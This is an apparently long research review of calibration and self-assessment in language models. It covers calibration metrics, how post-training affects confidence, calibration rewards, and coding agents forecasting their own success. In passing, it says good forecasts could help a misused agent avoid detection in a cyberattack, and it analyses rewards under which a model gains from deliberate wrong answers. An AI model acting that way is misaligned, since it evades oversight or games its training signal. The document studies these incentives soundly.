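A user could fairly object to this matching. If one model is right on 90% of the answers it marks "95%" and another on 60%, the first is much safer to believe, whether its small gap comes from good self-assessment or from good answers. The user will also never use the reweighted model. Raw ECE measured on a known kind of question is the right figure for choosing between models on that kind of question.

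Raw ECE is a poor guide once the questions change. The model that always states 95% has an ECE of 0.05 only while its accuracy stays at 90%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* reports that Qwen2.5 7B had an ECE of 0.043 on ARC-Challenge but 0.211 on TruthfulQA, where it was right 69.2% of the time. The study also tested five models on TruthfulQA using confidence cut-offs meant to keep errors below 20% on ARC-Challenge. All five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

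Calibration error measured at matched accuracy is more relevant to the claim that scale improves self-assessment. If a smaller and a larger model both give 95% confidence on every answer, and accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, ECE falls only because accuracy rose. Researchers could show this without reweighting by reporting accuracy alongside average confidence on right answers and on wrong answers. In this example, both averages would be 95% for both models.

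### AUROC and the errors that remain

AUROC compares right answers with wrong ones, so it doesn't depend on the number of each, and it stays the same if every right answer is given one weight and every wrong answer another. But a more accurate model gets different questions wrong, which can change AUROC in either direction.

AUROC can fall as accuracy rises if the remaining errors are harder to spot. Suppose a weak model gets 60 of 100 questions right with a confidence of 0.9. Of its 40 errors, 30 are on questions it can't answer, where its confidence is 0.3, and 10 are on trick questions, where its confidence is 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.875. A stronger model gets those 30 questions right with a confidence of 0.9 and fails only on the trick questions, again with a confidence of 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.5, although it is no worse at judging any question. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers from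 larger models are harder to classify, which suggests that this does happen.

AUROC can also rise with accuracy because the information that helps a model answer correctly also helps it judge the answer. Signal detection theory describes how this happens in a task with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model some amount of evidence, which is higher on average for positive sentences than for negative ones and follows a bell curve around each average. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off, called the criterion.

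The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the model's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"). Researchers calculate it as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of the normal curve. A model that answers "positive" for 84% of positive sentences and 16% of negative ones has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. As Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, explains, making one kind of error more costly moves the criterion but leaves d′ alone, so the theory separates what an observer can tell apart from how cautiously it answers.

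In this theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence is from the criterion. Most errors occur when the evidence is close to it. When d′ is large, right answers tend to lie far from the criterion, so confidence separates them from errors more easily. The table shows the AUROC of an ideal observer, which uses all its evidence, with the criterion halfway between the averages.

| d′ | Accuracy | AUROC |
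|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90 across the three observers, even though each judges itself as well as possible. This may explain part of the 0.83 correlation that Plaut and colleagues found between accuracy and AUROC. Most of their questions had more than two options, so the table's values don't apply directly.

### Metacognitive efficiency

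Psychologists correct for this with a measure called meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives metacognitive efficiency, also called the M-ratio. Suppose a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. An ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1 to produce that AUROC, so the model's efficiency is about 0.5. In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to the full set of ratings instead of calculating it from AUROC.

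In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) measured it for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others.

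Efficiency ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence reflected only part of the information behind its answers. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed between tasks much as d′ did, but efficiency did not differ significantly. A reader who saw only the AUROCs would have concluded that these models assessed their own answers better on some tasks than on others.

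DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but a lower efficiency. On speech and writing, DeepSeek had the highest d′ of the three models but the lowest efficiency, so being better at the task did not make it better at judging its answers.

Efficiency, measured by the M-ratio, does not fully correct for accuracy. Servajean and Servajean note recent evidence that the M-ratio still depends somewhat on d′ and on how confident the observer tends to be. It also can only be computed for tasks with two possible answers, which rules out most of the questions people ask a chat model.

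Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ran into that restriction. Early versions of the paper calculated the M-ratio for open trivia questions. The version of July 2026 drops it because an open question has no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. It uses a measure from information theory instead:

efficiency = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when the model's confidence is unknown, and I is how much knowing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its high-confidence answers and 50% of its low-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each. It is right 70% of the time overall, so H is 0.881 bits. Knowing the confidence lowers the uncertainty to 0.734 bits, so I is 0.147 bits and the efficiency, I/H, is 0.17.

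The table shows results for four open models, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the measure of confidence. The last column gives each model's accuracy on TriviaQA when it answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident.

| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Efficiency, TriviaQA | Efficiency, Natural Questions | Accuracy on the most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
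| Llama 3 8B, pretrained | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.145 | 74.0% |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.085 | not given |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.157 | 82.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.108 | 80.1% |

Gemma 2 was the most accurate model overall, but the Llama 3 chat model overtook it when each could decline half of the questions. Early versions of the paper reported that the ranking by efficiency was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy, a result that came largely from a marking error. The automatic marker often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After correction, the rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency was −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions, but four models are too few for either correlation to mean much. Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship,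 and warns that the corrected marker still rejects some right answers, more often for some models than for others.

Neither study establishes the effect of size, because neither compares several sizes of one model series. In Dai and Wang's comparison, the most accurate model also had the highest efficiency, but their formula corrects only weakly for accuracy, so some of that lead may again come from accuracy.

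## Experiments on training after pretraining

Training one pretrained model in two different ways keeps its size and pretraining data fixed, so any difference in confidence must come from the later training. The best-known example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which uses part of MMLU to compare the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D before and after post-training. The pretrained model's probabilities generally matched how often the options were right. Post-training made this match significantly worse but hardly changed the model's average exam score (73.7% before and 74.0% after).

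OpenAI's comparison covers one model and treats post-training as a single step. Experiments on open models separate the kinds of training.

### How rewards raise confidence

Take the earlier question whose answer is "yes" in 60% of cases, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes". Training changes q by moving the logit behind it. The average push on that logit is

next-token training: 0.6 − q

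one point per right answer: 0.2 × q(1 − q)

Next-token training stops raising q when it reaches 0.6, while training on the reward keeps raising it toward 1. If "yes" were right 90% of the time, the reward would push q upward four times as strongly, but q would still end at 1.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, lead models to near certainty. Both algorithms make a reply more probable if its reward was higher than expected. They limit how far one update can move the probabilities, but many small updates in the same direction add up. Rewarding only correctness doesn't correct stated confidence, since a right answer gets the same reward whether the model stated 60% or 100% confidence.

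Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of replies in which one is marked as preferred. Suppose people prefer reply X to reply Y 70% of the time. DPO's loss is lowest when training has multiplied the ratio of X's probability to Y's by

(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

where β is a setting chosen by the developer. With β at 0.1, this is about 4,800. The model then predicts people's preferences correctly but almost never writes Y. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), DPO gave the worst calibration of the methods compared.

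### Imitation compared with reward

Xie and colleagues tested their argument on the 4B chat version of Qwen3, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it further with GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, which applies the next-token loss to example answers. All three methods used the same data. They measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label on classification tasks and as a form of P(True) on open questions.

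Supervised fine-tuning of the 4B version of Qwen3 lowered average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, whereas GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The 30B version had an ECE of 0.116 and an AUROC of 0.810 without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning the 4B model improved calibration and failure prediction more than a sevenfold increase in parameters did. However, the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, so the gain could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

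Zhu and colleagues seem to contradict this. In their experiments, most of the decline in calibration came from instruction tuning, which also trains the model to imitate example answers. Three epochs of reinforcement learning from human feedback afterwards did not make calibration significantly worse.

The training examples probably explain the difference, since next-token training favours calibration only on questions that resemble the training text. Zhu and colleagues found that synthetic instruction data with an unrepresentative distribution did more harm. Xie and colleagues used data from the test tasks and, for mathematics and trivia, trained the model on its own correct answers. Training on its own answers also protected accuracy. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.6% with the model's own solutions but fell to 83.1% with the dataset's original ones.

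### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) brought stated confidence into the training of the reward model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead added a Brier term to the reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence q. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

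R = c − (q − c)²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of being right. That reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, and stating 100% gives 0.20. A reward for correctness alone would average 0.60 in both cases.

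The choice of scoring rule matters because a model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. The table shows the average reward an honest model receives under three reward functions.

| Chance of being right | Brier term alone | Correctness plus Brier term | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
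| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the Brier term alone, a deliberate mistake scores higher than an answer 90% likely to be right. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive. The log score can't replace the Brier term, because its penalties are unbounded and a deliberate mistake would still score higher than an answer 50% likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so some uncertainty was unavoidable. They also tested the models on six other datasets.

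| Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, both equal to its error rate, as they would be if it always gave 100% confidence. Training still lowered ECE on this task because accuracy rose by 23 points. On the other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, ECE rose.

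Training for correctness did not erase all the information about errors. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens in that model had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the RLCR model's stated confidence, but an ECE of 0.36. On mathematics, its AUROC was close to chance (0.52).

The RLCR model was still noticeably miscalibrated on the other tasks. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidences in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

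### The cost in accuracy

In Damani and colleagues' experiments, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point on the tasks they trained for. Other groups have found larger losses. Lee and Lee (2026, *RL-ARC*) repeated the comparison on three models, which they trained on mathematics problems and tested on six mathematics datasets. Each cell shows the result with the correctness reward, then with RLCR.

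| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9% → 54.8% | 0.40 → 0.22 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6% → 66.0% | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.66 → 0.76 |
| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.51 → 0.80 |

In *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), RLCR was 3.8 to 8.7 points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning in four comparisons. Both groups used RLCR as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. RLCR's improvement in calibration is therefore better established than the size of its loss in accuracy.

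In Lee and Lee's own method, the model also outputs a confidence r in its reasoning, and the reward includes an extra penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and r² when it is wrong. The method recovered much of the lost accuracy, and ECE fell further in all three models, to between 0.15 and 0.25.

With this penalty, however, a model no longer earns the highest expected reward by stating its actual chance of being right. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right does best by stating 40%. Some of the drop in ECE may therefore come from the reward favouring underconfidence, which helps as long as the model would otherwise be overconfident.

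### Longer reasoning

Studies disagree about whether reasoning models are better calibrated. Damani and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that slow thinking can improve calibration. They also cite Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models are overconfident and can become more so as they reason more deeply, but that introspection can help.

Part of the disagreement may arise because a reasoning model differs from an ordinary chat model in at least two ways. Its developers trained it with rewards, and it writes more before stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues separated these effects by testing their two trained models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty.

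| Reward | Analysis of uncertainty | Tokens per reply, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 92 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness | Yes | 224 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | No | 113 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness plus Brier term | Yes | 249 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The analysis helped both models, but the reward mattered much more. Studies that prompt a fixed model to reflect on its answer should therefore tend to find better calibration, while studies that compare a model before and after training for correct answers can find worse calibration, even though the trained model reasons for longer.

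The content of the extra text probably matters too. Damani and colleagues observe that a model usually settles on an answer while working out the problem. Writing an analysis of uncertainty prompts it to look for mistakes instead.

Differences in accuracy also complicate these comparisons, as the Qwen3 results at matched accuracy showed. Damani and colleagues used one 7B model and replies of a few hundred tokens, so their experiment can't show what happens over much longer reasoning.

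### Training models to recognise what they know

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained chat models to recognise which trivia questions they could answer. The model answers a question in one session, then reports in a separate session whether it knows the answer, without seeing its earlier answer.

Because the reward depends on both sessions, Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy instead of computing gradients. They made many copies of the model with small random changes to the parameters, scored each copy, and moved the original towards the changes that scored best. The rewards were:

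| | Model says it knows | Model says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the model's chance of being right is p, saying "yes" earns 2p on average and saying "no" always earns 1, so the model should say "yes" only when p is above 50%. Because "no" earns 1 whether or not the answer is right, the model gains nothing by making a deliberate mistake.

Park and colleagues measured the result with the d′ formula from signal detection. The hit rate is the share of right answers for which the model reported knowing the answer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers for which it reported the same.

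| Qwen2.5 size | Accuracy before → after | d′ before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 |

Before this training, d′ rose with model size. Afterwards the three models were nearly equal, and all had an AUROC of about 0.75 when Park and colleagues used the probability of "yes" as the confidence. The 3B model's AUROC was 0.601 before training. A smaller model could therefore learn much of the apparent advantage of size in failure prediction.

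For comparison, Gemini 3 Flash had a d′ of 0.68 without this training, although it answered 92.7% of the questions correctly. It claimed to know the answer to 96% of them, and it correctly answered 77% of the ones it said it didn't know.

Park and colleagues tested whether a model could score well just by learning which topics sound familiar. They first taught the 1.5B model invented facts, then gave it the self-knowledge training on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, so familiarity from pretraining can't explain the whole improvement.

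This reward trains failure prediction but not calibration, because a model maximizes its expected reward by answering "yes" whether its chance of being right is 60% or 95%. Consistent with this, confidence moved towards 0 and 1 after training.

### Distillation from a better-informed teacher

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the form Zhang and colleagues study, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. If the reply ends with a stated confidence, the student learns to imitate the teacher's confidence too. The solution in the teacher's prompt justifies high confidence, but the student will have to answer without it.

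To fix this, they replace the confidence before the student learns from it. The student answers each question eight times, and the share of right answers becomes the new target. If five of the eight are right, it learns to state 0.625. Kadavath and colleagues used the same kind of target for P(IK), but here the student learns to write the number in its reply.

The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on a chemistry test. The teacher received a reference answer in one version and a successful attempt by the model itself in the other.

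| Training | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 0.897 | 0.587 |
| Reference answers | 49.1% | 0.972 | 0.486 |
| Reference answers, with remedy | 50.0% | 0.382 | 0.266 |
| Successful attempts | 80.6% | 0.935 | 0.157 |
| Successful attempts, with remedy | 80.3% | 0.770 | 0.141 |

In Zhang and colleagues' distillation experiments, average confidence rose in all eight combinations of model, task and distillation method, but accuracy rose by more each time, so the gap between the two narrowed. These figures only partly support their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse.

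The remedy left accuracy almost unchanged, but it did not always produce good calibration. With reference answers, it turned overconfidence on the chemistry test into underconfidence. On a test of choosing software tools, average confidence almost matched accuracy (69.9% and 70.6%), yet ECE was still 0.228, so the model must have been overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others.

Zhang and colleagues measure failure prediction with a variant of AUROC that gives no credit for ties. On the tools test, the remedy raised this score from 0.085 to 0.555, but most of the increase could come from having fewer ties. A score of 0.085 is compatible with a standard AUROC of up to 0.54, and a score of 0.555 means only that the standard AUROC is at least 0.555.

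The remedy also transferred unevenly between tasks. Training on tools lowered the model's ECE on chemistry from 0.587 to 0.358, but training on chemistry lowered its ECE on tools only from 0.324 to 0.307.

In Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, distillation from reference answers left average confidence near 100% at every size. Under the remedy, confidence rose with accuracy, but the smallest model's average stated confidence was still only about 30%, while its accuracy was about 58%.

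### Commercial models on one chemistry test

Zhang and colleagues also gave the chemistry test to 12 commercial and open models, without training them on it. These are eight of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.8% | 0.838 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 0.802 | 0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.4% | 0.874 | 0.155 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.9% | 0.997 | 0.278 |
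| Qwen3.5-397B | 71.4% | 0.929 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3% | 0.608 | 0.106 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 1.000 | 0.424 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.6% | 0.974 | 0.498 |

Zhang and colleagues call the pattern a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration", meaning that greater capability doesn't eliminate overconfidence. The name is misleading, because more accurate models had lower calibration error. The correlation between accuracy and ECE across all 12 models is −0.87, calculated from their results. But all four Gemini models had an average confidence of at least 0.98, so ECE fell in that family only because the newer models answered more questions correctly.

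GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 are within 1.5 points of each other in accuracy, but their ECE ranges from 0.080 to 0.278, so accuracy can't explain the differences in their calibration. The models come from four developers, and post-training is one likely cause, although this comparison can't separate its effect from that of size or pretraining data.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that standard training will keep damaging calibration until developers make calibration a main criterion for evaluating models. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a commercial chat model can be well calibrated, at least on this one test. Anthropic has not disclosed how it trained the model, so we don't know whether it trained for calibration.

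## Predicting success before and during a task

Most of the confidence estimates discussed so far are for answers the model has already produced. A model can also predict whether it will succeed before it starts, and on a long task it can update that prediction as it works. These predictions are useful when an attempt takes time, compute or money, because confidence in a finished answer comes only after those resources have been used.

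Suppose an agent (a model that works through a task by running commands and editing files) needs $4 of computing to attempt a software repair worth $10. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. Halfway through, finishing costs only $2 more, so the agent should continue if the chance is above 20%. A confidence estimate made after the work is done can help someone decide whether to use the repair, but it comes too late to save any of the $4.

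Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested models' forecasts of their own success in three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They note that good forecasts could also make an agent more dangerous if misused. A failed step in a cyberattack can lead to detection, and an agent that knows in advance what it can't do could avoid trying it.

### Forecasts for single coding tasks

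The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model read a task and estimated, as a percentage, its chance of solving it in one attempt. The prompt included an instruction not to solve the task yet and a warning that failing it later would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted the task in a separate session.

Barkan and colleagues compared models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, ranking the models in each family by capability, measured as the average score on four benchmarks. Every model was overconfident, with an average forecast above its success rate, but most had an AUROC above chance. Forecasts improved with capability only in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell with each more capable model and AUROC tended to rise.

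The rise in AUROC is better evidence that Claude's self-assessment improved than the fall in overconfidence, because overconfidence falls if the success rate rises and the forecasts stay the same. But Claude's AUROC started low, and most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. Improvement in one model family out of three is also weak evidence for a general link between capability and forecasting.

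### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, the model played a software contractor and received nine contract offers, one at a time. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and received the result. All earlier contracts stayed in its prompt.

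Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that every model had solved (271) or every model had failed (193). The experiment included one sequence of nine contracts for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were solvable for every model. This removes differences in accuracy from the comparison. Some tasks had to be replaced for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. However, a model could do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for models in general.

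Since half the contracts are solvable,

average profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, as does declining everything. Perfect choices earn 50 cents per contract.

A model can raise its profit without getting better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose it forecasts a 95% chance of success on 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, and an 85% chance on the rest, which gives it an AUROC of 0.70. If it accepts every contract with a forecast above 50%, it accepts them all and earns nothing. If it learns from experience to accept only those above 90%, it takes 60% of the contracts and earns an average of 20 cents per contract offered, but its AUROC is still 0.70.

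By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it kept accepting almost as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only small gains in AUROC. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and average forecasts were still above 50% at the ninth contract.

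Forecasts did guide decisions. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its forecast was above some threshold, and Barkan and colleagues used the thresholds to estimate how much each model disliked losses. If w is the profit so far, u(w) is how much the model values it, and p is the threshold, then at the threshold the model is indifferent between accepting and declining:

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

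If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, a model with no profit so far and a threshold of 80% has u(−1) = −4, so it weighs losing a dollar four times as heavily as gaining one. By this measure, every model was risk-averse and made approximately rational decisions given its forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. A model may also have a high threshold because it has failed several "90%" tasks and learned to discount its own percentages. The estimates can't separate this from risk aversion.

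Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off in both experiments so that a model couldn't solve the whole task in its hidden reasoning and then report confidence in a finished answer. The results therefore don't show how well a model forecasts when it can think about the forecast first.

### Forecasts during a long task

The third experiment allowed reasoning because its tasks were too long to solve without it. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that each require an agent to find and fix a fault in existing code. The models could make up to 70 tool calls (commands or short programs that they run). They estimated their chance of eventually succeeding after each call and gave a final estimate after submitting the repair. According to the prompt, the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than solving the task.

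Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Only four ended with a significantly higher AUROC than they had after the first call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task.

All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose at first because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. Their confidence then rose gradually on tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models regained much of the lost AUROC when they reflected on the submitted repair.

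GPT-4o was the only model to become substantially less overconfident, and it was also the weakest at the tasks. Reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC.

### Newer coding agents

The newest models in those experiments date from late 2025. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three slightly later models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 100 lines across four files. The paper extends P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed".

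A second agent, built on the same model as the agent repairing the code, made the forecast. In one version, it did so before the repair began, when it could read the code but not run it. In another, it did so after seeing the finished repair. In a third, it was prompted to look for bugs in the finished repair before judging it. Each cell shows overconfidence in percentage points, then AUROC.

| Model | Success rate | Before the work | Reviewing the repair | Looking for bugs |
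|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35 / 0.62 | 39 / 0.58 | 26 / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77 / 0.53 | 55 / 0.51 | 40 / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37 / 0.64 | 34 / 0.55 | 20 / 0.64 |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Gemini's average forecast of success before starting a task was 99%, which leaves almost no room to distinguish one task from another.

Forecasts made before the work had a higher AUROC than ordinary reviews afterward in all three models, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer. But the differences are not statistically significant, and the samples are small, with only 22 successes for Gemini. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals for AUROC are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

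Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. In GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, a nearly uniform drop that ordinary recalibration could have produced with less computation. In the other two models, confidence fell more on bad repairs, as it should, but the difference was again not significant.

Kaddour and colleagues also took estimates partway through the work. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, so it went from overconfident to underconfident. The extra doubt didn't help identify failures. Opus's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, while Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Opus's falling confidence is the opposite of the pattern in the Sonnet models, whose confidence rose. One possible reason is that the Sonnet models were judging their own work, whereas here a separate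 agent was watching, with a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion.

There is less evidence on the newest models. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to forecast how long a task would take them, not whether they would succeed. Most forecasts were too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their work will take.

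### One attempt or many

The coding studies score each forecast against a single attempt. A model's replies vary from one sample to the next, so that attempt may succeed or fail by luck. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes response calibration from capability calibration. Response calibration compares confidence with whether one particular answer is right, while capability calibration compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of its answers that would be right if it answered many times.

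Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 6 of 10 samples, and take 0.6 as its expected accuracy. The ideal forecast for the question is then 0.6, while the ideal confidence in a finished answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table shows how three forecasts score against each target.

| Forecast | Average squared error against one answer | Squared error against expected accuracy |
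|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

The two columns always differ by 0.24, the variance (0.6 × 0.4) of a result that is right 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the average Brier score against single answers equals the error against expected accuracy plus a term that no forecast can remove, the average of p(1 − p), where p is the expected accuracy on each question.

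Luck also limits how high AUROC can go. If a model has a 90% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 30% chance on the rest, and forecasts those probabilities exactly, its AUROC against single attempts is only 0.81. Some of the modest AUROCs for coding agents may therefore reflect unpredictable outcomes as well as poor self-assessment.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of expected accuracy, with a standard error of 0.15 in the example. Yang and colleagues drew 100 samples per question, which would reduce that error to 0.05.

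One use of expected accuracy is to predict pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.6 of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 84% in two attempts and 97% in four. Estimating p from a single graded answer would give either 0 or 1, and so predict a 0% or 100% chance of success for any number of attempts.

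Yang and colleagues tested this with a probe, a small linear model that predicts expected accuracy from the language model's internal state after it reads the question. The probe resembles P(IK), but training it leaves the language model unchanged. For gpt-oss-20b, with 16 attempts at each of the MATH-500 mathematics problems, the probe's mean squared error was 0.007, compared with 0.040 for predictions from one marked answer. The probe did worse for Qwen3 8B on the harder AIME competition problems, where its error was 0.250, compared with 0.231 for predictions from one marked answer.

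The other use is deciding where to spend computing power. If a question has already had k attempts, one more raises the expected number of solved questions by

p(1 − p)^k

If three questions have expected accuracies of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.1, the first two attempts should go to the two easier questions. The third should go to the 0.6 question again, where it adds 0.24 to the expected number of questions solved, and the fourth to the hardest question, where it adds 0.10. A second attempt at the easiest question would add less than 0.05. On MATH-500, this method solved more problems with gpt-oss-20b than giving every question the same number of attempts, whether the forecasts came from the probe or from the model's own statements. The method is useful only where something, such as a set of software tests, can identify the right answer among the attempts.

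The quality of stated forecasts varied greatly between models. gpt-oss-20b's forecasts were closer to its expected accuracy than random numbers were on all seven datasets, while Qwen3 8B's were worse than random on three. This difference is not good evidence about the effect of size, because Qwen3 ran without reasoning, whereas gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model and could have worked out the answer before forecasting. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off to prevent this.

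Another problem is that training a model to forecast its own success can change which questions it can answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training models to choose between solving a question and delegating it before they answer. The training labels come from several attempts by the original model, but the evaluation uses new labels that reflect what the model can do after training.

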